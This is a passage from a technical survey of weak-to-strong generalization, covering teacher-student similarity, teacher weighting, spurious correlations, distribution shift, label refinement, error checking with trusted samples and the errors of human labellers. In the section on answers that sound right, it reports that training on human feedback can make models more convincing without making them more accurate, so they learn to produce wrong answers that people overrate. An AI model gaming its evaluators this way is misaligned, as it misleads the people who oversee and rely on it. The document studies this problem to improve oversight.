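If two models make different mistakes, each may have learned things the other has not. Using 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues tested whether this difference predicts how much a student improves. The teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models will often agree just by both being right. Goel and colleagues adjust for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Imagine that each model picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement, o, is the average probability that the two picks match. For yes-or-no questions, if the models give the correct answer average probabilities of a and b, the agreement expected by chance is

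$$e=ab+(1-a)(1-b),$$

and the similarity is

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}.$$

For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, then e is 0.54. An observed agreement of 0.7 gives a similarity of 0.16/0.46 ≈ 0.35, and an observed agreement of 0.54 gives zero.

Goel and colleagues measured how similar each student was to its fine-tuned teacher before the student was trained. This similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's improvement over its own earlier accuracy (not its gain over the teacher), so students that were less like their teachers tended to improve more.

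Much of this relationship reflects how much more accurate the teacher was at the start. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35. This correlation was still statistically significant, but the 180 training runs are not independent because they share seven models and 15 tasks. Based on the squared correlations, similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in improvement, but only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. Goel and colleagues add that they have not shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

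A more direct measure of inheritance is the student's accuracy on questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The trained student answered 71.9% of these correctly, so it repeated about 28% of the mistakes that better supervision would have prevented.

The student was also right on 42.2% of the questions the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the student gained from its teacher. Some of it could be chance, because two training runs of the same model also disagree on close questions. If a student could combine everything the teacher and the ceiling model each got right, its accuracy would be 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the ceiling model alone.

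Such differences may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### Choosing a teacher by what the student keeps

A student can do better with a less accurate teacher. In the three-feature representation used earlier, suppose the truth is (2, 0, 0) and the student uses only features 1 and 2. Teacher A is (2, 0.5, 2), with an error of 4.25, and teacher B is (2, −1, 0), with an error of 1. The student cannot represent A's large error in feature 3, so its own error is 0.25 after learning from A, compared with 1 after learning from B.

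Li and Cai extend this reasoning to students that learn from a weighted average of several teachers' labels. As with a single teacher, the student inherits only the part of the averaged error that it can represent.

With A and B, the most accurate labels and the most useful labels come from very different weights:

| Goal | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error of averaged labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
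| Most accurate labels | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Best student | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 0 |

The second set of labels has almost three times the error of the first but produces a perfect student, because the two teachers' errors in feature 2 cancel out. Li and Cai prove that the avoidable part of the student's error can be arbitrarily many times larger when teachers are weighted for accuracy than under the best weighting.

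Choosing the best weights still requires information about the truth. Li and Cai show this by adding a second teacher to their earlier example with the independent features u, z and v. The teachers are now 2u + z + v and −2u + z − v, and the student uses only u and z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8. If the truth is −u/2 − v, they are 3/8 and 5/8. The student observes the same data in both cases. Any choice of weights made without correct labels therefore leaves its error at least 0.25 above the minimum in at least one case, and equal weights leave it exactly 0.25 above the minimum in both.

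A modest number of correct labels can help. Li and Cai's method uses n correct labels to choose weights for m teachers. If the squared value of the correct answer averages at most 1 at every input, the student's expected error is at most (m − 1)/n above the minimum. With five teachers and 400 correct labels, this bound is 0.01, regardless of how many features the student has.

These results cover squared loss and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels they are trained on, such as a linear final layer on frozen features. The experiments are all synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors were spread evenly in all directions, but 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

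### Spurious correlations

Cows are often photographed in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognise the animal partly by its background. This spurious correlation fails for the minority of cows that stand in deserts. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how such minority cases affect a student.

In this model, the correct answer depends only on core features, such as the animal's shape. The teacher's representation mixes these with background features. The student's representation does too, but it has no more background features than the teacher's, and they may be different ones. The share of minority cases is η_ℓ in the teacher's labelled data, η_u in the student's unlabelled data, and η_t in the test data.

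The formulas are simplest when the two models use unrelated background features and the student has plenty of weak labels. Leaving out a factor that both errors share, they are

$$\text{teacher's error}=p+R\,(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=1+R\,(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2.$$

Here p is one more than the number of background features that the teacher uses. R measures how clearly those features separate the minority from the majority. For p = 2, R = 20 and a test set with equal numbers from both groups, the formulas give:

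| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

The student does best when its data have the same imbalance as the teacher's, even though the test set is balanced. This is because the student lacks the teacher's background features, so it learns the teacher's error averaged over the backgrounds in its own data, and that average is smallest when the mix matches the teacher's training data. If the models share background features, the student inherits more of the teacher's error and the best mix can differ.

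The second row shows that a mismatch can make a student worse than its teacher even with unlimited weak labels. Liu and colleagues find that, with these shares, this happens whenever R is greater than 12.5(p − 1).

The shared factor is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features, divided by the number of correct labels the teacher trained on. All these errors shrink toward zero as the teacher gets more correct labels. The model describes random error that an imbalance makes worse. It does not cover the more worrying kind of systematic error, in which the teacher would keep relying on the background however much data it had.

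#### Image experiments and a remedy

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets with spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, for example, the type of bird correlates with the background, and in BFFHQ, age correlates with gender. They used five pretrained vision models as teachers and students, and trained only the final layers.

When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student's average gain rose as the student's data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on the original, imbalanced data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets if the student's data had the same imbalance, and it fell as the student's data became more balanced. Both results match the theory, although the theory is about regression and the experiments used classification tasks.

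Their remedy is to follow ordinary training on weak labels with a second round on only the examples about which the student is most confident. The second round uses the loss (1 − P^q)/q on each example, where P is the probability the student gives the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. This loss limits the penalty for giving a weak label low probability. If P is 0.01, cross-entropy is about 4.6, while the new loss with q = 0.7 is about 1.4.

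The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with ordinary training. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, where objects are correlated with backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21.1% in relative terms. These figures measure how much the remedy helped students, not how many students outperformed their teachers.

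When the teacher's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples. This selection tended to remove minority cases, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's mix, so the remedy works partly by discarding examples where the teacher is unreliable. All three failures occurred in this setting.

### Unfamiliar data

A teacher may also have to label data unlike its training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label versions with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

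They then tried three datasets with more natural shifts, with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the teacher and DINO, a much stronger pretrained vision model, as the student. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | What changes | Teacher | Ordinary student | Student with RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photos) | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
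| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Ordinary training recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap, compared with about 61% for the same kind of teacher and student on ImageNet without a shift.

RAVEN, the method that Jeon and colleagues propose, uses several teachers that differ only in their random starting weights. Such teachers vary more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it matters which of them the student follows. RAVEN works in two steps:

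1. The student trains on examples where all the teachers agree, with equal weight on each teacher.
2. It then trains on all the examples, and the training adjusts both the student and the teachers' weights to reduce the disagreement between the student and the weighted labels.

With three teachers, RAVEN recovered 16.1% of the gap, leaving students far below the ceiling. Averaging the three teachers equally raised recovery to 10.4% on its own, so more than half of the improvement came from averaging out their random errors, and the rest came from RAVEN's two steps.

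In most runs, the teacher that was most accurate on the new data ended with the largest weight, although training used no correct labels. Li and Cai's example shows that no method can guarantee this in general. RAVEN favours teachers whose labels the student can fit easily, which works if the student's pretrained features suit the task better than they suit the teachers' mistakes. Jeon and colleagues warn that the weights may instead simply favour the teacher most like the student's untrained final layer, which the first step is meant to prevent.

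Shifts did less harm on text. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, ordinary training recovered 11% to 50% of the gap, depending on the models, and RAVEN 54% to 86%. When a teacher trained on helpfulness comparisons supervised a student on harmlessness, recovery was 22% with ordinary training and 59% with RAVEN. But some of these percentages come from small gaps. For one pair of models on medical exam questions, RAVEN raised recovery from 18% to 43% by adding only half a point of accuracy.

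Jeon and colleagues also question whether teachers that differ only in their random starting weights can represent the variety of human experts. When the image teachers had different architectures instead, RAVEN recovered 9.7% of the gap.

Training on easy problems may not improve a student's performance on hard ones, even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. On much harder puzzles, these models did about as well as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, however, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

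### What refinement leaves behind

Label refinement, in which the student rewrites the teacher's answers before training on them, should remove many of the teacher's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows why some error remains. Like the earlier work on refinement, it models the pretrained student as a mixture of concepts, and the task is to use the right concepts in the right proportions.

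The student has to infer the concept from the teacher's examples, and it will sometimes infer the wrong one. The refined labels then contain concept k in the proportion

$$\hat q_k=\sum_{j} q_j\,P(\text{infer } k\mid \text{concept } j),$$

where q_j is the correct proportion of concept j. Suppose the task uses only the concept (1, 0, 0), but the student infers (0, 1, 0) for 10% of its answers. A model trained on the refined labels learns the average, (0.9, 0.1, 0), which has an error of 0.02. More refined labels would not reduce this error, because they would contain the same mixture.

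Longer prompts can reduce this error, as the earlier bound for refinement showed. But if the teacher's answers resemble a wrong concept more than the right one, extra examples make the student more likely to infer the wrong concept.

The same paper proposes an idealised procedure that removes this error as the data grow. It estimates the student's concepts from the student's answers, and the correct proportions of those concepts from the teacher's answers. It then matches the teacher's concepts to the student's and gives each of the student's concepts the teacher's proportion. If the teacher always speaks like a pirate but gets its facts wrong, the procedure uses only the student's pirate persona, which keeps the student's knowledge.

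The guarantee requires the student to already have the right concepts and enough data to tell them apart. Each of the teacher's concepts must also be closer to its counterpart than to any other. Even then, learning can be very slow. For mixtures of linear functions, the guaranteed distance from the correct function shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. The paper presents the procedure to show that better methods are possible, and warns that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

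A small experiment tested a simplified version with GPT-4o mini as the student. The procedure was to sort the student's answers into clusters, then fine-tune the student on the cluster closest to the teacher's answers. The student learned the desired persona without becoming less accurate. Plain training on weak labels reduced accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The task was favourable, as in the earlier pirate experiments.

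## Can the conditions be checked without the right answers?

Only some of the conditions can be checked without the right answers. Every kind of theorem so far has at least one condition that depends on them, so nobody can verify that condition with only the two models and unlabelled inputs.

This is less of a problem when researchers are explaining a past success on a benchmark, because they have the correct labels and can find out afterwards which conditions held. Mulgund and Pabbaraju did this when they trained students on correct labels to learn why the gain fell short of the misfit. But if people want a guarantee before they rely on a student, they must be able to verify its conditions on a task where correct labels are scarce or missing.

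| Theorem | What it assumes | Measurable from unlabelled inputs | Needs correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | The student class is convex and contains the truth, and the student fits the weak labels as closely as it can | The misfit | The teacher's error, and whether the class contains the truth |
| Expansion | Wrongly labelled and unlabelled inputs have enough suitable neighbours, and the student treats neighbours alike | The student's overall disagreement with its teacher, and how often it answers neighbours differently | The teacher's error in each class, and the amount of expansion |
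| Variance | The teacher's errors are mostly random, and the student's filtering removes little of the truth | How much predictions vary between teachers, and how strong each feature is | Errors that all the teachers share, and which features the truth depends on |
| Pretraining | The student already has, or strongly favours, the right feature or concept | Which features vary most, and how the student already answers | Which feature or concept is the right one |

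We can't tell from the measurable quantities whether the student improved. The variance between teachers is the same whatever the correct value is. In Wu and Sahai's model, unlabelled inputs could at best reveal the few favoured features, only one of which determines the label. The expansion theorems treat each true class separately, so the disagreement they use is only partly observable. Without correct labels, we can measure the student's disagreement on all film reviews together, but not on the truly positive ones alone.

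### Testing for expansion

Lang and colleagues designed a test for expansion that works, in principle, on a finite sample. Take the case of wrong labels. Each student in the class produces a set U, the correctly labelled reviews that it classifies both correctly and robustly. The test compares two proportions:

$$\frac{\text{share of wrongly labelled reviews that have a neighbour in } U}{\text{share of correctly labelled reviews that are in } U}.$$

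The expansion c is the smallest value of this ratio over all the sets that are large enough to count.

The denominator is easy to estimate from a sample, but the numerator is not, because two random samples of reviews will probably contain no paraphrases of each other, even if every review has many paraphrases in the population. Lang and colleagues therefore assume a neighbourhood oracle, a procedure that takes a wrongly labelled review and returns a correctly labelled neighbour. If that neighbour is in U, the original review has a neighbour in U, but if it isn't, the original might still have a different neighbour in U. A poor oracle can therefore make the expansion look too small, but not too large.

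Suppose the oracle returns a paraphrase of each of 200 wrongly labelled reviews. A robust student is right on 120 of the paraphrases, which gives a numerator of 0.6. It is right on 400 of 500 correctly labelled reviews, which gives a denominator of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.75.

For the film reviews, Lang and colleagues built the oracle from language models. A paraphrasing model rewrote a review without using "horrible" or "incredible", which produced a neighbour that the teacher leaves unlabelled. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence in that neighbour to include the word that triggers the correct label. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden".

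#### How much data the test needs

The finite-sample theorem limits how far the estimated ratio can exceed the true one, for every set U at once. Let the sample contain a wrongly labelled inputs and b correctly labelled ones. Let V be the VC dimension of the family of sets, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide up in every possible way. If every set makes up at least a fraction q of the correctly labelled inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess is at most

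$$4\big(4+\sqrt{\gamma}\big)\sqrt{\frac{V\ln\frac{2e(a+b)}{V}+\ln\frac{8}{\delta}}{a\,q^2}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{bq}{a}.$$

The excess shrinks as the sample grows, so finite data can in principle confirm expansion, but the constants are far too large for practical use. For a very simple family (V = 10), with q = 0.5 and twice as many correctly labelled inputs as wrongly labelled ones, limiting the excess to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 29 million wrongly labelled inputs. The IMDb training set has 25,000 reviews in total. Bounds that must hold for every possible dataset are often very loose, so a much smaller sample might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

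Even with enough data, checking the condition requires finding the set with the smallest ratio. Checking every subset exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. The theorems need the condition to hold only for sets that students can produce, and Lang and colleagues leave open whether those can be checked efficiently.

They used a heuristic instead. They trained the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the weakly labelled reviews, and took the smallest of the five students' ratios. Five sets can easily leave out the worst one, which makes the estimate too high, while an imperfect oracle makes it too low. The test doesn't show which effect is larger.

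#### Where the correct labels come in

The test also requires correct labels to separate the reviews that the teacher labelled correctly from those it labelled wrongly. The oracle requires them too, because a paraphrase counts as a neighbour only if its correct label is the same as the original review's. To enforce this, Lang and colleagues used a classifier trained on correct labels and discarded any paraphrase that it put in the other class.

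That classifier was more accurate than the student trained on weak labels, so anyone who can run this version of the test already has a better classifier than the student. The test still serves its stated purpose of finding evidence that expansion occurs in real data, but researchers can't use it to guarantee in advance that a student will succeed, only to explain a success afterward.

The search for the worst set is needed only for a guarantee that covers every student in advance. Once a particular student has been trained, the proof uses only the set that student produces. With the same settings as before, the bound for a single set requires about 18,000 wrongly labelled inputs instead of 29 million. However, measuring the trained student's error directly takes much less work.

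### Predicting the student's error from representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to predict, without any labels for the task, how well a student will do. They propose that a student copies its teacher's unavoidable mistakes when it can represent them. Which mistakes these are depends on the two models' features, which anyone can compute from unlabelled inputs.

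The calculation starts by running both pretrained models on the same n inputs and keeping the directions in which each model's features vary most. For each model, let K be the n × n table of inner products between the features of every pair of inputs, and let

$$P=\tfrac1n K\big(\tfrac1n K+\beta I\big)^{-1}.$$

If y is a list of n labels, Py is the list of predictions that ridge regression with penalty β would make after training on them. P_t is the teacher's matrix and P_s is the student's. When y holds the correct labels, (I − P_t)y is the part of them that the teacher misses, and P_s(I − P_t)y is the part of that error that the student picks up.

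Xue and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the average squared difference between the student and the ceiling model is approximately

$$\tfrac1n\,\lVert P_s(I-P_t)\,y\rVert^2.$$

The theorem assumes that the main directions are nearly the same in the sample as in the population, and that the remaining features are either very weak or behave like uniform noise.

This formula still contains the correct labels y, so Xue and colleagues remove them by considering the worst case. The norm ‖P_s(I − P_t)‖ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any list of labels, so the difference between student and ceiling is at most the square of the norm times the average squared label.

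#### An example with two possible truths

One of their examples shows that the worst-case bound can be loose. Let y and z be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let the correct answer be y. The student's main feature is y, and the teacher's is √0.6·y + √0.4·z. The teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16. The square of the norm is 0.4, so the worst-case bound guarantees only that the student is no worse than its teacher. A sharper version uses ‖P_s(I − P_t)P_s‖ and gives exactly 0.16, but it also requires the ceiling model's error, which is zero here but generally can't be measured without correct labels.

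Suppose the correct answer is z instead. Neither model's features change, so both norms stay the same. But the teacher's error is now 0.6 and the student's is 1.24, because the student cannot represent z and learns only the teacher's irrelevant use of y.

The same example shows that the misfit must be measured on new inputs. Besides its main feature, the student has a very large number of weak noise features, which bring its misfit with the teacher's labels on the training inputs close to zero. On new inputs, when the correct answer is y, the misfit is 0.24, which is exactly the gain.

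#### How well the prediction worked

Xue and colleagues tested the norm in three settings. In each one, they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher:

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, commonsense reading | Whole model |

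They then ranked the teachers by the norm and by the error of the resulting student. The two rankings were strongly correlated in all three settings, including the third, where the theory doesn't strictly apply because training changes the features. The norm was also a better predictor of the student's error than the teacher's size. Some of the narrower molecular teachers produced better students than wider ones did, probably because the narrower ones were pretrained for longer. Among the smaller language-model teachers, size predicted the student's error poorly, but the norm still tracked it.

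The calculation uses no labels, but choosing its settings may require them. The settings are how many directions to keep and how large a penalty to assume. For the language models, Xue and colleagues tried up to 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best result. Picking that combination requires knowing the students' true errors. The worst combinations still gave a correlation of about 0.6, which is a safer figure to expect without labels.

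This kind of correlation helps with choosing a teacher, but it doesn't show that the student will beat that teacher. If the teacher and student had identical features and almost no penalty, the norm would be close to zero, the best possible value. The student would come close to its ceiling, but so would the teacher, and there would be no gain. Xue and colleagues predicted the student's final error rather than its improvement, so their result is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that students improved less when they resembled their teachers.

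### What a trusted sample buys

The most direct check is to obtain correct labels for a random sample of inputs and count the student's mistakes. If e is the student's true error rate and ê is its error rate on n sampled inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|\hat e-e|\ge \varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where the e on the right is the usual mathematical constant. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738. About 740 correctly labelled inputs are therefore enough, however large the model is and whatever pattern its errors follow. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

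The sample must not be used to train or choose the student. If people use the same sample to compare 20 students and want all 20 estimates to be within 5 points, they need about 1,340 labels. This calculation doesn't apply when the number of comparisons is unlimited, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues with AI agents.

Estimating the gain is harder, because it involves two error rates. Comparing teacher and student on random inputs takes about 2,950 labels for the same margin and confidence. On yes-or-no questions, however, only the disagreements matter, and finding those takes no labels. If the models disagree on a fraction d of inputs and the student is right in a fraction w of those cases, then

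$$\text{gain}=d\,(2w-1).$$

In the example at the start, d was 35% and the student was right in 25 of 35 disagreements, which gives the gain of 15 points. If d is known from many unlabelled inputs, correct labels for about 360 disagreements would be enough to estimate that gain to within 5 points. Unlabelled inputs can therefore be used to find the disagreements, where correct labels are most useful.

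With such a sample, people can judge a particular student without the theorems. The theorems can still help them decide which teacher or training method to try, and explain why it worked.

#### What the sample cannot cover

A small sample gives little information about rare failures. A mistake that occurs on one input in 10,000 has a 93% chance of not appearing in a sample of 740 inputs. If such mistakes are very harmful, an accurate estimate of the average error provides little reassurance.

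The gap is larger when nobody can label some of the inputs. Suppose people can reliably judge 80% of a model's programs, and exactly 5% of those are wrong. The model's overall error could then be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how many of the remaining programs are wrong. Collecting more labels for programs that people can judge would not narrow this range.

The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the sample. For example, a trusted sample of ordinary photographs would not have shown how badly Jeon and colleagues' student models did on corrupted ones.

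Expansion could in principle connect the inputs that people can label to those they can't. People can often tell that two questions have the same answer without knowing what it is, so they could verify some of these links. But a paraphrase of a question that nobody can answer is usually just as hard. Paraphrases would help only if some of them turned hard questions into ones that people can judge.

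## Do human supervisors make the kind of errors the theorems allow?

Some human errors are the kind the theorems allow. If one labeller misreads a question and another presses the wrong key, their mistakes follow no pattern, and a student that learns from many such labels can average them out. But if most labellers are misled by the same argument, the student can learn to make the same mistake.

Most weak-to-strong experiments use a small model as the teacher, so they reveal little about how human error divides between these two kinds. People may be better teachers in one respect. A single model usually labels the whole training set, so its quirks recur throughout the labels, whereas human labelling projects usually spread the examples over many people. If each example goes to a random labeller, one person's dislike of long answers affects only that person's share of the labels and acts like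 noise for the student. Only biases that labellers share still form a pattern.

### How much several labellers can help

Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5\approx 0.84.$$

If their errors are fully shared, all five always give the same answer, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

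Most groups probably fall somewhere in between. For numerical ratings, let v be each person's average squared error and ρ the correlation between two people's errors, and suppose the errors average zero. The mean of m people's ratings then has an average squared error of

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.3, five people reduce the error to 44% of one person's, and no number of people can reduce it below 30%.

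Voting can also fail when people judge independently, if some questions mislead most of them. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy and 40% are misleading, and each labeller gets 90% of the easy ones right but only 40% of the misleading ones. Each labeller's overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote of five gets 99% of the easy questions right but only 32% of the misleading ones. A very large crowd would get nearly every easy question right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

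| Labellers' errors | One labeller | Majority of five | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all questions alike | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Independent, some questions misleading | 70% | 72% | 60% |
| Fully shared | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last column shows how well a student does if it learns the most common answer to each question. In the second row, this student does worse than a single labeller.

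The rate at which labellers agree does not show which row applies, because high agreement rules out frequent random errors but not shared ones. Two people who agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions could each be right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They could also each be right only 70% of the time, if they share a single judgement on 57% of the questions and judge the rest independently.

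### Evidence from human labels

Even experts make many errors on specialised questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, but at most 72% of the difficult graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark. These figures don't measure how much of the error is shared among experts.

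*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a task that a language model did much better. Five annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which the man wrote. They were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and on 53.8% of the 48 pairs that served as examples for the model. With correct examples in its prompt, the model reached 80%, but examples with the human labels did not bring out its full ability. If 53.8% is the average for one person and the annotators' errors were independent, a majority vote of the five would have raised accuracy on the examples only to about 57%.

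The human labels in this test were perfectly consistent, which seems to mean that nobody's answer changed when the two posts swapped places. This kind of check can detect contradictory answers, but it misses the errors of a labeller who always applies the same wrong stereotype.

The same paper used Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Each training pair has one human label, while the test standard was the majority preference of four people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model generate its own labels by searching for a consistent set in which each label could be predicted from the others. A model trained on these labels matched the majority's preferences substantially better than one trained on the single human labels. This suggests that individual human labels contained errors that ordinary training did not average out. But the test could not reveal errors that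 all four people shared, such as preferring a confident wrong answer, because it treated their majority preference as correct.

People also supply information that a model lacks. When the goal was to prefer poems that mention the sun, the self-labelling method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Even noisy human labels would have provided some evidence of that preference.

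#### Answers that sound right

Persuasive wrong answers are a more serious problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

The theorems mostly assume that the inputs come from a fixed population. In training from human feedback, people judge the student's own answers, so the student can learn to produce more of whatever people overrate. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but look better to people than any correct answer. Such answers hardly matter in a random sample, but if people choose their favourite out of 100 answers, they will pick a wrong one about 63% of the time. Adding labellers with the same weakness would not change this.

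Errors from hurried labelling may be easier to deal with. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) started with unreliable task demonstrations. Supervisors compared each demonstration with an alternative written by the model, and the better-rated version went into the training set. The model then trained from scratch on the revised set, and the process repeated. This worked better than direct preference optimization, a standard way of training a model directly on such comparisons, both with simulated supervisors and with people working under time limits. But time pressure probably causes slips more often than shared misconceptions, so these results don't show that the method would correct errors most people make.

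### Leaving out doubtful labels

People can say that they don't know. The expansion theorems allow for this, since their teacher may leave inputs unlabelled.

Letting labellers skip questions they are unsure about helps more when those are the questions they would get wrong. Suppose a labeller would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong but may skip 400. If the skipped questions include 250 of the mistakes, only 50 of the remaining 600 labels are wrong, about 8%. If they include only 120 of the mistakes, the error rate stays at 30%. Labellers are likely to keep persuasive wrong answers because they feel confident about them.

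Several methods try to detect unreliable labels automatically. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) queries the teacher several times, then drops uncertain labels or gives them less weight. But a person with a firm misconception would give the same wrong answer each time and look reliable. The paper says that its methods may not fully handle human labels, and that future work should consider annotators' biases and expertise.

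*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts whether each weak label is right. The student then trains only on the labels predicted to be right. The paper reports that in several domains this worked almost as well as training on correct labels. However, the network bases its predictions on the teacher's internal features, which nobody can read from a human teacher. With human teachers, the method would need some other sign of reliability, such as stated confidence or response time.

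#### Using the student's answers instead

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace the teacher's labels wherever the student seems to know the answer already. Their method works as follows:

1. The student answers questions from a dataset with correct labels and learns to predict which of its answers are right.
2. On the new task, it uses its own answer wherever it gives itself more than an 80% chance of being right.
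3. For every other question, it keeps the teacher's label but adjusts it slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
4. The student trains on the resulting mixture.

They trained the predictor on ARC, a set of school science questions, and used a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach a 14-billion-parameter one. They also tested a version that included the ARC training but used only the teacher's labels on the new task. These are the test accuracies in percent:

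| Task | Teacher | Plain training | ARC training, no selection | Selective training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Selective training did best on all three tasks, and again when the much weaker GPT-2 was the teacher. But the fourth column's gain over plain training is about three quarters of selective training's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra training with correct ARC labels, and less from choosing which of the teacher's labels to use.

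The predictor also became less reliable on harder and less similar tasks. The ARC-trained predictor was given pairs of questions, one that the student could answer and one that it couldn't. It scored the answerable question higher 89% of the time on SciQ, 64% on Winogrande (a commonsense test) and 48% on GSM8K (a set of maths word problems). Random guessing would give 50%. With correct labels from GSM8K itself, the predictor reached 69%. Lang, Huang and Li conclude that the student's knowledge of its own ability generalises to a degree. The GSM8K result suggests that this generalisation can fail on harder tasks, where a method like this would be most needed.

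### Can people label only the easy cases?

Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to train the student only on cases that people judge reliably and rely on it to generalize to harder ones. How people err on the hard cases then matters less, because nobody has to label those cases.

Hase and colleagues measured it with a ratio similar to the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{hard}-\text{untrained}}.$$

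All three terms are a model's accuracies on hard questions, when it is given easy labelled examples, no examples, or hard labelled examples. Difficulty was mostly defined by human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. With eight or ten examples in Llama 2 70B's prompt, easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on four datasets.

Easy examples can even be better than hard ones, because people label them more accurately. When Hase and colleagues added label errors to science and maths questions, a classifier trained on easy questions with 10% wrong labels did better on hard questions than one trained on hard questions with 20% wrong labels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college-level questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

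They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. Weak labels play the same role in the pretraining theories, and both are limited if the model lacks that knowledge.

#### Learning to judge instead of solve

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty and treated the first three levels as easy. They trained a reward model on easy problems to check both the individual steps of a solution and its final answer. A second model, also trained on easy problems, then wrote many solutions to each test problem. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the reward model's score.

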